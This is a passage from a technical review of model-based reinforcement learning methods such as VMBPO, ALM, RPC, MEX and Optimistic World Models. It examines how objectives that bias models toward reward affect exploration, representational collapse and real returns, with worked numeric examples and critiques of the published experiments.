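On deterministic tasks, these weights should have no effect. The weight, exp(ηr + V(s′) − Q(s, a)), compares one outcome with a score that covers all possible outcomes. When only one outcome is possible, the two are equal, so every weight is 1 and the ideal model update is ordinary maximum likelihood. In practice, the networks for V and Q are not exactly consistent, and the weights vary with their errors. An error of 2 in the exponent gives a weight of 7.4, and an error of −2 gives 0.14. Chow and colleagues interpret the weighting as focusing the model on transitions that turned out better than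 expected.

This would explain why VMBPO's scores are so close to MBPO's on most tasks. Both methods use groups of seven model networks with the same architecture. Chow and colleagues tested them on six simulated tasks. With the best settings for each method, VMBPO's average return on Walker2D was 3,592 and MBPO's was 3,575. The clearest difference was on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where VMBPO averaged 2,695 and MBPO 2,203, but both standard deviations were above 900. The highest average on HalfCheetah, 13,273, came from PETS, a planning method whose models train only on data, although its results varied widely.

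VMBPO's lead was larger when Chow and colleagues averaged over all the learning rates they tried. It scored 8,645 on HalfCheetah against 7,573 for MBPO, and it led on five of the six tasks. They credit the shared objective for the improvement. But VMBPO also updates its policy differently and applies the log-ratio penalty to it, and they did not test a version with all the weights set to 1. The extra robustness could come from any of these differences.

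They did vary the amount of simulated data, using 128, 256 or 512 simulated transitions per update on three tasks. More simulated data generally sped up learning, although it could slow learning early on, while the model was still inaccurate. This suggests that the model became accurate enough to be useful, but it doesn't show that weighting by value was the reason.

Eysenbach and colleagues report that MnM-approx did significantly better than VMBPO on the three Gym tasks. They took VMBPO's learning curves from the VMBPO paper, so differences in the code could account for part of the gap. The result also cannot show that the lower bound is a better objective than a risk-seeking one, because MnM-approx does not maximize the lower bound and its model has the same exponential weighting as VMBPO's.

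The table below also includes aligned latent models (ALM), the method from Ghugare and colleagues that predicts a learned summary of the state.

| Algorithm | What the theorem requires | What the working version changes | What ties the model to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLBO, from Luo and colleagues | A limit on policy change, and a joint search for the model and policy with the highest return minus penalty | Drops the limit and stops the return from training the model | The model's entire loss, which is its prediction error on recorded runs |
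| MnM-approx, from Eysenbach and colleagues | The logarithm of the reward and an exact log-ratio penalty for the policy | Gives the policy the plain reward, without logarithm or penalty | A classifier that learns from recorded transitions, with the value term pulling against it |
| VMBPO, from Chow and colleagues | An exact log-ratio, for a bound on the log-likelihood of success instead of the return | Keeps the objective but estimates the log-ratio and values with networks | Maximum likelihood on recorded transitions, with weights that depend on estimated value |
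| ALM, from Ghugare and colleagues | The logarithm of the reward and the log-ratio penalty at full weight | Drops the logarithm and cuts the policy's penalty to a tenth | A KL term that compares predictions with summaries of real next states |

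## Latent models that drift toward states that are easy to predict

ALM, the last algorithm in the table, predicts a learned summary of the state instead of the state itself. An encoder network computes the summary, and training updates it along with the model and the policy. The joint objective can then rise in another way without any gain in real return, because the encoder can leave out whatever is hard to predict. The policy can also avoid states where prediction is hard. Either change can lose information or reduce reward without making the model overstate the policy's return.

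### A perfectly predictable summary with no information

Suppose an encoder outputs the number 5 for every state. A model that always predicts 5 is then never wrong, but a policy that receives only this output cannot tell states apart. Researchers call this failure representational collapse. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with value learning, where real rewards constrain the predictions. A loss that only compares predicted encoder outputs with later ones lacks that constraint.

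Collapse can also be partial. A 50-number summary may contain only a few independent numbers, or it may keep the background of an image and lose the object that matters.

### A bound that holds even for a blind agent

ALM has an encoder e(z | s), which gives the probability of summary z in state s, a latent model m(z′ | z, a), which predicts the next summary, and a policy that sees only the summary. Ghugare and colleagues prove that, for positive rewards and any number of steps K,

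log[(1−γ) · real return] ≥ E_q[r̃₀ + γr̃₁ + … + γᴷ⁻¹r̃_{K−1} + γᴷ log Q(s_K, a_K)]

r̃ₜ = (1−γ) log r(sₜ, aₜ) + log e(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) − log m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

Here Q is the real return from step K onward, multiplied by 1−γ. The proof follows the same steps as MnM's, and MnM's bound is the special case where the summary is the full state and K is infinite. The log-ratio now compares the model's prediction with the encoder's summary of the real next state, so the agent doesn't need the probabilities of the states themselves.

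Under the distribution q, the real environment supplies the states, but for K steps the agent acts on the summaries that the model predicts, without observing those states. The theorem holds for every encoder, including a constant one, and it can favor an encoder that discards useful information.

Suppose a light comes on after a robot's first step, red or green with equal probability. Turning left gives a reward of 10 on green and 1 on red, and turning right gives the reverse. A robot that reads the light earns 10. In the bound, the robot chooses its turn from a prediction made before the light comes on, so it is right half the time, and its average log reward corresponds to a return of 3.16. An encoder that distinguishes the colors cannot improve this score, and it incurs a penalty because the model cannot predict the color. The penalty is infinite if the encoder's summaries of red and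 green never overlap. An encoder that ignores the light avoids the penalty, so maximizing the exact objective produces a robot that ignores the light and earns 5.5 on average.

The problem affects only the first K steps, because Q describes an agent that observes normally. Ghugare and colleagues prove that the bound never gets tighter as K increases. They use K = 3 in their main experiments.

### How the algorithm trains each part

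The working algorithm splits the objective into two losses. For the encoder and the model, it starts from a recorded state and predicts K steps ahead with the recorded actions. It then maximizes the discounted sum of

r_θ(z, a) − KL(m(z′ | z, a) ‖ ē(z′ | s′))

plus the predicted value of the last summary. Here r_θ is a learned reward predictor, s′ is the real next state from the recording, and ē is the target encoder, a copy that moves 0.5% of the way toward the current encoder at each update. Every prediction in this loss therefore faces a real outcome, and the comparison doesn't depend on a classifier.

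To train the policy, the algorithm predicts K steps using the policy's own actions. The data has no recorded next states for those actions, so a classifier estimates the log-ratio, as in MnM. The policy maximizes the sum of the predicted reward, 0.1 times this estimate, and, as before, the value of the last summary.

The reward and value predictors learn only from real transitions, and their errors do not train the encoder. This limits how much optimism can build up. In MnM-approx, an average error of 1 in the value of each predicted next state added up to 99 at γ = 0.99, because the value function learned from the model's own predictions. In ALM, the same error in each of three predictions adds about 2.9, and the rest of the return estimate comes from the value function, whose estimates are based on real next states. Those estimates can still be too high for actions the agent has rarely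 tried.

Computing reward from the predicted summary also changes what the objective measures. In the example with the light, the model can now predict a red or a green summary at random, the policy can choose the matching turn, and the predicted reward is correctly 10. But the earlier gamble between 10 and 1 is a problem again, because the model can raise its score by predicting the summary of the lucky outcome too often. The theorem rules this out because its q takes states from the real environment. In an appendix, Ghugare and colleagues derive a best model that weights real trajectories by their reward, but this derivation also lets q change the probabilities of the states. The algorithm is closer to this derivation than to the theorem. In a deterministic environment, the difference disappears once the predictions are accurate.

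### The argument that the departures are harmless

Ghugare and colleagues lowered the policy's penalty weight below the theorem's value of 1 because this slightly improved their results. They also left out the logarithms of reward and value. They acknowledge that, with these changes, the objective is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

They argue in an appendix that leaving out the logarithm is nearly equivalent to changing the weight of the penalty. If we add a large constant a to every reward, then

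log(r + a) ≈ log a + r/a

The first term is the same for every policy, so dropping it leaves the plain reward divided by a. Multiplying the whole objective by a restores the reward's scale and gives the penalty a weight of a.

The approximation is sound, but it supports a much larger penalty. Ghugare and colleagues use a = 10,000. ALM also drops the factor 1−γ in front of the reward, so at γ = 0.99 the matching weight is 1,000,000, ten million times the policy's actual weight of 0.1. As Ghugare and colleagues note, adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged only if episodes never end early. In the standard Walker2d and Humanoid tasks, episodes end when the robot falls, so a bonus of 10,000 per step would make staying upright almost the only goal.

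Their experiments with the logarithm are more informative. Taking the logarithm of reward and value directly made performance much worse, possibly because it flattens the differences between actions. A version with shifted rewards did as well as the version without a logarithm. If it used the formula they plot, a(log(r + a) − log a), this is unsurprising, because that formula barely changes the reward (10 becomes 9.995). Using the logarithm only in the loss for the encoder and model made no difference to performance, which is an early sign that the reward in this loss has little influence.

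### Was the model ever seeking reward?

ALM performs well. After 200,000 real steps, it had the highest return on four of five simulated robots in a comparison with methods that train the model and policy on different objectives. On a simplified Humanoid task it scored 5,306, compared with 501 for the most similar of those methods. Ghugare and colleagues credit the shared objective, and they tested its parts by removing them one at a time:

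| Removed term | Effect |
|---|---|
| KL term for the encoder and model | Performance drops severely |
| Classifier term for the policy | Learning becomes less stable, especially on Ant and Walker |
| Value term for the encoder and model | Little change |

The value term is the part of the loss that most directly favors optimistic predictions, and ALM does about as well without it. Ghugare and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest looking for tasks where an optimistic latent model would help. Their possible explanation is that optimism helps mainly by encouraging exploration, which the value network's ordinary overestimates may already do. Removing the value term may still leave some pressure toward reward, since the loss also contains the predicted rewards for the first few steps.

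The KL ablation suggests that this pressure was real, because without the KL term the encoder gave different states the same summary. A consistency loss cannot have caused this collapse, since the ablation removed it. The remaining terms train the encoder and model only to increase predicted reward and value, and giving every state whichever summary currently has the highest prediction is one way to do that. This probably happened here, much as the naive model at the junction predicted a 10 after every turn. The evidence is thin, however, because the published plot follows a single coordinate of the summary along one run of HalfCheetah.

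The KL term lets us calculate how far the value term should shift a prediction. Suppose the encoder's summary of the next state is Gaussian, and predicted value rises by v for each standard deviation in some direction. Moving the prediction by k standard deviations raises the objective by kv through the value term and lowers it by k²/2 through the KL term, so the best shift is k = v. Predicted values on HalfCheetah can approach 1,000, so v could easily be 10, and a fully optimized model would then be wrong by ten standard deviations. Yet the trained model's predictions stayed close to the real summaries for about 20 steps, though it was trained to predict only three. Either value changed little across the summary's normal range, or training stopped far short of this optimum.

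Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, removed the pressure toward reward completely in a simplified ALM without the reward model or multi-step predictions. Their latent model learns only to match the next summary, while the encoder also learns from the errors of an ordinary value function. After 500,000 steps, across 12 seeds, this version matched ALM on Ant and beat it on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. ALM did better on Humanoid, which Ni and colleagues attribute to ALM's policy updates through the latent model. These results show that most of ALM's benefit doesn't require optimism. They don't show that optimism was harmful, because the simplified version also uses a different policy update.

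The evidence suggests that the loss pushed the model toward reward, but that the KL term kept this push small enough to have little effect. Most of ALM's advantage probably comes from its learned summaries. When Ghugare and colleagues replaced the encoder with the raw state, which makes the method resemble MnM, it performed much worse. All of these tasks are nearly deterministic, so they are a poor test of whether a latent model would exaggerate the chance of outcomes that only sometimes happen.

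Ghugare and colleagues also compared ALM's score with returns measured in the environment on Ant and Walker2d. The score was biased, as they expected of a lower bound, but its error varied less than that of REDQ, a method that takes the lowest estimate from a random subset of its value networks. A consistent error affects the choice of actions less than a varying one. They did not separately measure the model return without the penalty, which is the quantity that optimism would inflate.

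### How stop-gradients slow collapse

Even if the consistency loss permits a constant summary, ALM does not learn one, partly because the target encoder acts as a stop-gradient on the next summary. Training therefore reduces the gap between the predicted next summary and its target by changing only the prediction.

A summary with a single number shows the effect. Let x be a list of numbers that describes the state, x′ the next such list, φ the encoder's weights and z = φ·x the summary. The model predicts wz, and its error is ε = wz − φ·x′. If gradient descent takes very small steps on the average of ε², with no stop-gradient, then

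rate of change of |φ|² = −4E[ε²]

The weights shrink as long as any error remains, so training can reduce the error by shrinking the summary toward zero. With a stop-gradient on φ·x′, the rate becomes −4wE[zε]. If w is the best possible predictor, this rate is zero because a least-squares fit leaves errors uncorrelated with z, so the summary can still change direction but cannot shrink.

Tang and colleagues prove more generally that, with a stop-gradient, an always-optimal predictor and infinitely small steps, the vectors that make up a linear encoder keep their lengths and the angles between them. In 100 randomly generated environments, removing either the stop-gradient or the optimal predictor made the vectors start to merge. Tang and colleagues also found partial collapse at ordinary learning rates. Ni and colleagues extend the theorem to models that take actions into account and to slowly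 moving target encoders like ALM's, but their proof still covers only linear networks trained without a reinforcement learning loss.

The theorem still allows a number that has the same nonzero value in every state, because that number also keeps its length. Tang and colleagues show that, when transitions are equally likely in both directions, training moves the summary toward the features that the dynamics preserve best from one step to the next. A constant is the best single feature by that measure. If the summary has several numbers, the others have to hold something else, but training will tend to fill them with whatever is predictable, whether or not it affects reward.

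A stop-gradient also doesn't change which solutions are optimal. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that, in a related method for images, the collapsed solution still has the lowest possible loss. The stop-gradient protects against collapse through the path that training takes. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) add in *LeWorldModel* that updates with stop-gradients and slowly moving targets generally do not minimize any well-defined objective. So the device that stabilizes ALM also stops its encoder and model from strictly maximizing one shared quantity.

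Stop-gradients reduce the loss of information in deep networks but do not fully prevent it. Ni and colleagues measured how many of the 50 numbers in the summary were linearly independent. Without a stop-gradient on a squared-error loss, the count fell from 50 to a low value and returns dropped, especially on tasks with many state variables. The count fell less with KL losses like ALM's. On 20 gridworld tasks with rare rewards, the count held steady when the target moved slowly but fell somewhat when the target was an exact copy with a stop-gradient. The linear theory does not predict this difference.

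Some newer methods try to meet the theorem's other condition, a nearly optimal predictor, by training the predictor faster. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) uses a higher learning rate for it, and the method in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its encoder at 0.3 times the learning rate of its dynamics model. ALM seems to rely mainly on the slow target, since its published settings list a single learning rate.

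### Other safeguards, and what they leave out

Training the encoder to predict reward accurately can also prevent collapse, because a constant summary cannot distinguish good states from bad ones. This signal is weak when rewards are rare. Ni and colleagues describe an earlier method, CRAR, that predicted rewards but whose summaries still collapsed when rewards were rare, until its developers added a term that pushes summaries apart. ALM lacks the safeguard of reward prediction because errors in its reward predictor are not used to train the encoder. Its encoder is trained to increase predicted reward rather than to make the prediction accurate.

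LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues, protects against constant summaries with a loss term that makes the summaries in each batch follow a Gaussian distribution. It needs no stop-gradient or target encoder. It also trains without rewards, so nothing in its training pushes it to favor good outcomes. On a block-pushing task, planning with LeWorldModel succeeded 18% more often than planning with an earlier method that needed seven loss terms.

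A varied summary can still omit what the task needs. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested LeWorldModel and two other safeguards on a task with cups. All three avoided collapse, but their summaries mixed tipped cups with upright ones, so a planner that compares summaries would have trouble choosing the right actions. Requiring the model to reconstruct the image is one way to keep more detail. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a robot policy improved less when the model's training left out reconstruction. Maes and colleagues found the opposite for planning, so the best summary may depend on how the agent uses it.

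### When it pays to stay where prediction is easy

Even with a good encoder, the log-ratio penalty gives the policy a reason to avoid unpredictable states. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, study this preference by itself. Their method, RPC, trains the encoder, model and policy on one objective with the reward

r + λ[log m(z′ | z, a) − log e(z′ | s′)]

The term in brackets is the negative of a penalty on the information the agent gets from the next observation that its model did not already predict. The algorithm adjusts the weight λ to keep the total amount of this information within a chosen limit. The policy trains on real transitions and the model never generates transitions, so the model produces no estimate of the policy's return that could be too high.

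A constant summary would incur no penalty here either, but the agent would have to act without information about the state and would lose real reward. The encoder therefore keeps only information that improves reward enough to justify the penalty. Leaves blowing across a road are unpredictable, but a car whose encoder ignores them incurs no penalty for driving past. MnM would heavily penalize driving on the same road because its model has to predict the full state.

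In a simulated driving task where the car earned reward for speed and for avoiding collisions, policies with smaller information budgets overtook fewer cars. In another driving task, they kept a longer distance from the car in front. The policy used more information whenever another car was within 15 meters, and it could avoid this by staying more than 30 meters back.

This caution is useful when observations or dynamics may change. RPC kept more of its reward than the alternatives when Eysenbach and colleagues randomly removed observations from two simulated robots. On Ant, policies with small bit budgets were more robust to heavier bodies and more slippery ground. An adversary that disturbed the robot could flip it over when the policy used three or more bits per observation, but not when it used fewer.

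An agent that stops observing and relies on its model is also guaranteed a return at most R_max·√(C/2) below that of the observing agent, where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the total information used, in nats. With positive rewards, this guarantees nothing once C reaches 2. At 0.3 bits per observation, one of the limits tested in the experiments, C is about 21 for γ = 0.99. The measured robustness is therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

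The preference for predictable states lowers return when the best course of action needs close attention. Suppose a quiet road gives a reward of 5 per step and requires no information, while a busy road gives 6 but requires 2 bits per step. With a penalty of 0.3 per bit, the busy road is worth 5.4 per step and the agent takes it. With a penalty of 0.6, it is worth 4.8, so the agent takes the quiet road and loses 1 unit of reward per step. Eysenbach and colleagues state that policies that use few bits often earn less on the task they trained on, and they consider this trade-off probably unavoidable. A milder form appears in ALM, where raising the weight of the policy's penalty from 0.1 toward 1 slowed learning in some environments. Ghugare and colleagues attribute this to stronger compression.

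The penalty can also hurt exploration, which may be why it made the early version of MnM worse on the drawer task. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for information while it explores and penalizing it for information only when it improves its policy, but they do not test this.

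## Biasing a model toward reward on purpose

A penalty on unpredictable outcomes can keep an agent from exploring. An accurate model can too, because an agent that follows its model may never try the actions that would reveal the model's errors. In 1982, researchers in adaptive control, the study of controlling systems with unknown dynamics, proposed deliberately biasing the model toward reward to remedy this. Their model overstates returns by design, and the agent's experience is supposed to correct the overstatement.

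### A model that is right about everything the agent does

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 4, and a gamble, which gives 10 or 1 with equal probability. The gamble is better, with an average reward of 5.5, but the agent isn't given the probabilities. It gambles twice and gets 1 both times, which has a probability of 1/4. The maximum-likelihood model now predicts that the gamble always gives 1, so the agent switches to the safe action. The model's predictions for the safe action are always correct, so the agent never gambles again and never collects the data that would correct the model's error about the gamble.

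If an agent always follows the best policy in its maximum-likelihood model, the model becomes accurate for the transitions that this policy produces but can stay wrong about all others. Control theorists call this the closed-loop identification problem, and Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) trace its analysis to the 1970s in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent avoids the problem if any two candidate models differ for every state and action, because all data then help to tell them apart, but even a choice between two slot machines doesn't meet this condition.

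In the limit, the model is accurate wherever the policy goes, so the policy's return in the model equals its real return. The policy is also the best one in the model, so the best return in the model cannot exceed the best real return. The errors that remain can only understate what other policies would earn.

This is compatible with the optimizer's curse, which makes the predicted return of a selected policy too high on average. If the agent keeps collecting real data, overestimates tend to be temporary, because the policy tries the overrated actions and collects data that correct the model. An underestimate can last forever, because the policy avoids the actions that would reveal the error.

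### Reward-biased maximum likelihood

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, countered this one-sided error with a bias in the opposite direction. After t recorded transitions, the agent chooses the model q that maximizes

α(t) · max_π J(π, q) + (1/t) Σ log q(s′ | s, a)

and then follows the best policy in that model. Here J(π, q) is the average reward per step that policy π earns in the model over the long run, and the sum covers the recorded transitions. This is a joint objective, and its second term, the ordinary log-likelihood, is the data term.

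The weight α(t) has to meet two conditions:

- α(t) goes to zero.
- t·α(t) grows without limit, so α(t) shrinks more slowly than 1/t.

The product t·α(t) is the total weight of the reward bias, measured against the sum of the log-likelihoods instead of their average. In the example, suppose the gamble has paid 1 on all n attempts. Raising the model's probability of a 10 lowers the likelihood of those attempts but increases the best return in the model. The increase outweighs the loss once the total weight exceeds about 0.365n. After two failures this threshold is 0.73, and when the total weight passes it, the model's probability of a 10 jumps from zero to about 0.70 and the agent gambles again.

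If α(t) were proportional to 1/t, the total weight would stay constant, and a long enough run of bad luck could end the exploration for good. When the total weight grows without limit, the agent always resumes exploring eventually. The other condition limits how many steps this exploration wastes. Suppose the gamble's reward really is always 1. With α(t) = 1/√t, the agent gambles on about 2,700 of its first million steps, or 0.27%, and this share keeps falling. With a constant weight of 0.01, it gambles on about 2.7% of its steps forever.

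The convergence proof, as Mete and colleagues restate it, is a chain of comparisons. The growing total weight ensures that the best return in the limiting model is at least the best real return. The shrinking α(t) preserves the accuracy of maximum likelihood along the policy's own path. Therefore

best real return ≤ best model return = policy's model return = policy's real return ≤ best real return

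and all of these must be equal. The policy is optimal, and the model no longer overstates its return. The result concerns averages over time, so the agent can still make poor choices on a vanishing share of its steps. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate for actions that the policy avoids.

The 1982 result covers only the long run. For environments with finitely many states, Mete and colleagues prove that regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy, grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. In their simulations, the method did better than two standard exploration algorithms, UCRL2 and Thompson sampling.

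The regret theorem assumes that the agent knows in advance which transitions are impossible, so the model can overstate the probability of lucky outcomes only if they can actually occur. The theorem also requires a very large weight on reward. With ten states, four actions, a smallest nonzero transition probability of 0.1 and a gap of 0.1 between the best and second-best policies, the total weight after a million steps must exceed about 6.7 million. The reward term then dominates the data, so the guarantee becomes informative only in far longer runs. The formula also requires knowing the gap between the two best policies. *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2019) finds that this gap also matters for choosing how fast the bias should grow in slot-machine problems.

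### The overstatement gathers where data are thin

Suppose an action leads to a good or a bad outcome, and the agent has recorded each of them half the time. The good outcome is worth 10 more, and the weight α is 0.01, so the weight times the value gap is 0.1. If the policy takes this action once per run, and the action supplies a share f of all recorded transitions, the model's probability x for the good outcome maximizes

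0.1x + f · [½ log x + ½ log(1−x)]

The result depends heavily on f:

| Share of the data from this action | Model's probability of the good outcome | Overstatement of the return |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.525 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 4.95 |

The model barely moves away from the observed frequency when there is a lot of data, but predicts the good outcome almost every time when there is little. The return-weighted model that is best for the lower bound instead favors high-return outcomes by the same factor however much data the agent has.

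Trying the action more often reduces the overstatement. Suppose the agent has 10,000 recorded transitions, 100 of them from this action, and the model gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95. If the agent takes the action 900 more times and again sees each outcome half the time, the action's share of the data rises to 9% and the model's probability falls to 0.72. If the action proves worse than another one, the policy stops choosing it, and the largest overstatement shifts to some other action with little data.

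At a constant weight, the bias depends on the action's share of the data, not on the number of observations. An action that supplies 1% of a million transitions has 10,000 observations, enough to estimate its probability to within about 0.01, but the model would still predict 0.95. So α(t) has to shrink as data accumulate. Mete and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's probability differs from the observed frequency by at most √(A/2n), where A is the total weight and n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state. Four times as many observations halve the bound.

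The correction also relies on the model learning properly from the new data, which is harder for neural networks than for tabular models. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that an optimistic agent with several learned models can keep favoring the least accurate ones, which can make most of its experience useless or even harmful. The SLBO paper also reports unstable optimization when a model is trained to raise the return.

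### Maximize to Explore

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, extend the guarantee to large environments, where the agent cannot keep a separate estimate for every state. Before each episode, their method, MEX, chooses the model and policy that maximize

J(π, q) − η · L(q)

where J is now the total reward in one episode and L is the summed negative log-likelihood of all earlier data. The weight η stays fixed for all K episodes and is proportional to 1/√K. Relative to the summed log-likelihood, the return therefore has a weight proportional to √K, much like the total weight under α(t) = 1/√t.

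With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over K episodes of H steps is at most a constant times

√(d · (H log(HK/δ) + log M) · K)

where M is the number of candidate models and d measures how hard the environment is to learn. Apart from logarithms, a hundred times as many episodes reduce the average regret per episode to a tenth. The theorem assumes that the real dynamics are among the candidates, as Luo and colleagues' theorem does. It also assumes that d is small, which means roughly that a model that fits past data well cannot keep being badly wrong about the policies it recommends.

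The proof splits regret into two parts. One is the best real return minus the model return, and the other is the model return minus the real return of the chosen policy, which is exactly the overstatement. Liu and colleagues bound only the sum, but their inequalities also limit the overstatement by itself. Let O be its total over all K episodes, E the total prediction error of the chosen models on earlier data, multiplied by η, and S a quantity that grows like √K apart from logarithms. Ignoring constants,

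E ≤ S + O and O ≤ E/2 + S

The left inequality holds because the chosen model scores at least as high as the real dynamics. The chosen model can fit the data worse only if it predicts more reward than the best policy really earns, and that excess is at most O. The right inequality is the assumption about d. Together, the two inequalities give O ≤ 3S. The model can overstate the return by a lot in any one episode, but the average overstatement per episode shrinks like 1/√K. No bound of this kind holds for MnM's optimal model, which overstates the return even with unlimited data.

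The deep-learning version adds one term to the model update of MBPO, the earlier maximum-likelihood baseline. The algorithm simulates a transition, then compares the reward and the value of the next state with the agent's value estimate for the starting state and action. If the result is higher than the estimate, the added term makes that transition and reward more likely under the model. According to Liu and colleagues, this term is the only difference from MBPO, so comparing the two isolates its effect, which the MnM experiments did not do.

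On simulated robots that earned a reward only after reaching a target speed, MEX beat MBPO by a consistent margin, averaged over five random seeds. On the standard versions of the harder tasks, MEX learned faster and reached higher returns. This is good evidence that biasing the model toward reward can improve the real return, at least for an agent that keeps collecting data. The experiments measure only real returns, so they don't show how much the model overstated them.

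### The link to confidence sets

A more common form of optimism uses a confidence set, which contains every model that fits the data within some tolerance. The agent picks the model from that set and the policy that together give the highest return. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note in *SOMBRL* that this search usually requires too much computation for environments with many state variables.

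The reward-biased objective leads to the same kind of model without a constrained search. Suppose a model maximizes the weighted return minus its misfit to the data. Any model that fit at least as well and had a higher best return would have scored higher, so no such model exists. The chosen model is therefore the most optimistic member of a confidence set whose tolerance equals its own misfit. The agent sets the weight, which determines the tolerance, instead of setting the tolerance directly.

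*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes reward-biased likelihood as the Lagrangian dual of the confidence-set method. Liu and colleagues reject that description for MEX because it fixes the weight in advance, whereas a true dual method would adjust it to the data. The disagreement is about how to set the weight and doesn't affect the argument above.

In the thin-data example, the two methods can still differ greatly in how optimistic they are. With 100 observations, a 95% confidence interval around 0.5 reaches about 0.60, far below the 0.95 that the biased objective gives. A weight 25 times smaller would lower the biased objective's value to roughly 0.60.

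### When the agent cannot try the action, or should not

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets the correction. If 1% of its data involve the action in the example, the model's probability stays at 0.95, and the agent's final policy may depend on it. Optimism has no offsetting benefit here because the agent cannot explore.

For this reason, methods for fixed datasets often reverse the bias. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a reward-biased likelihood to fit a reward model to human preferences between a language model's answers. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method adds the value term when the agent can collect new data and subtracts it when the dataset is fixed. But pessimism isn't always better. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*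 (2025) reports that, for slot-machine problems with fixed data, optimistic, pessimistic and neutral rules all have the best possible worst-case performance, and each can beat the others on particular problems. Pessimism does better when the data often include good actions.

Dangerous actions are a harder problem, because the correction requires the agent to experience the bad outcome. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 otherwise, for an average of −9.01, while doing nothing gives 0. The agent has recorded 10,000 transitions, and 100 of them come from this action, including one disaster. With α = 0.01, the biased model lowers the probability of a disaster from 1% to 0.001% and values the action at 0.99. The model reduces the probability further for more severe disasters, so in this example the predicted loss from them stays below about 0.01 per attempt,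 however severe they are.

The agent therefore takes the action again. With a constant weight of 0.01, it stops only when the action supplies about 28% of its data. If outcomes keep matching the observed frequencies, reaching that share takes about 3,700 more attempts, with about 37 more disasters. The agent then does nothing until the share falls again and resumes the action when it does, so in the long run it takes the action about 28% of the time. With a weight of 0.0001, the agent rejects the action at once but tries it again whenever the share falls below about 0.28%.

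A weight that meets the convergence conditions doesn't solve this. Because the total weight grows without limit, the agent eventually retries every action that might still be good, however often that action has failed. The regret theorem of 2020 also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite average time, whatever policy it follows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover environments where a mistake is irreversible, such as one where a robot can break.

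### Optimistic World Models

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues brought reward-biased likelihood to two current systems that learn from simulated experience: DreamerV3 and STORM, a similar system that uses a transformer as its dynamics model. They keep the ordinary training loss, which ties the model to recorded data, and add

−α Σ A · log q(s′ | s, a) − η Σ H(q)

Both sums run over the steps of simulated trajectories. A is the advantage, the return that followed a state in the simulation minus the return that the value network predicted there. The agent divides this difference by the typical spread of returns, so the loss doesn't depend much on the scale of the rewards. When a simulated return is higher than predicted, the loss raises the probability of the transitions that led to it. This loss has the same form as the policy's loss, with the next state in place of the action. H(q) is the entropy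 of the model's prediction, and this term rewards the model for keeping several outcomes possible.

Mete and colleagues use a constant α of 0.0001, and their Atari benchmark allows 100,000 actions per game. A rough calculation with these values shows that the bias matters mainly for transitions the agent has seen only a few times. If a good outcome exceeds a bad one by one unit of advantage, each has occurred half the time, and simulated runs reach the transition about once each, an ideal model would give the good outcome a probability of 0.71 after ten observations and 0.525 after 100. At α = 0.1, the probability would still be 0.71 after 10,000 observations, and performance did drop sharply at that value in the experiments.

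The constant weight does not meet the convergence conditions because it never goes to zero. Mete and colleagues acknowledge that a constant is probably too simple, and also tried schedules that shrink the weight over time. They have not proved convergence for the version that uses neural networks and gradients.

The gradient version also loses part of what makes the original method work, because it can't easily find rewards that never appear in simulation, though it can amplify those that sometimes do. In the gamble example, two failures led the maximum-likelihood model to give the 10 a probability of zero, and exact maximization raised it to 0.70 in one step. A gradient estimated from simulated runs cannot do this, because the policy has stopped gambling and the model never produces a 10 for the loss to reinforce.

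This may explain why removing the entropy term made performance worse. A model that predicts only one outcome has no better outcome to reinforce. Too much entropy also hurt performance. With η = 0.03 instead of the standard 0.000003, the agent learned nothing on a task where it had to swing up a pole for rare rewards. The entropy ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the reward bias, because part of the improvement could come from more varied simulations. Isolating it would require keeping the entropy term and setting α to zero.

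### How much of the improvement is real

The headline result is on Atari100K, a set of 26 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, the optimistic version of DreamerV3 raised the mean score from 97% to 153%. Nearly all of this 55-point gain comes from two games. Recalculated from the published scores, the gain is 30.6 points from Krull, 23.0 from Up N Down and 1.6 from the other 24 games combined. Mean scores rose in 14 games, fell in 11 and stayed at zero in one.

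The medians show which improvements were typical. The Atari and robot results below come from ten random seeds.

| Task | DreamerV3, mean | Optimistic version, mean | DreamerV3, median | Optimistic version, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 8,320 | 16,816 | 8,955 | 7,215 |
| Up N Down | 24,954 | 91,717 | 14,185 | 51,325 |
| Private Eye | 894 | 1,676 | 100 | 100 |
| Acrobot Swingup Sparse | 8.4 | 34.6 | 1.5 | 28.0 |
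| Cartpole Swingup Sparse | 664 | 747 | 762 | 784 |

In Krull, the median fell while the mean doubled, so a few very high scores account for the gain. The improvement in Up N Down looks real, but rewards in that game are frequent, and optimism should help most when they are rare. Rewards are rare in Private Eye, but the typical run did not improve within the two hours of play. With much longer training (40 million samples), the optimistic version's mean score was nearly twice DreamerV3's.

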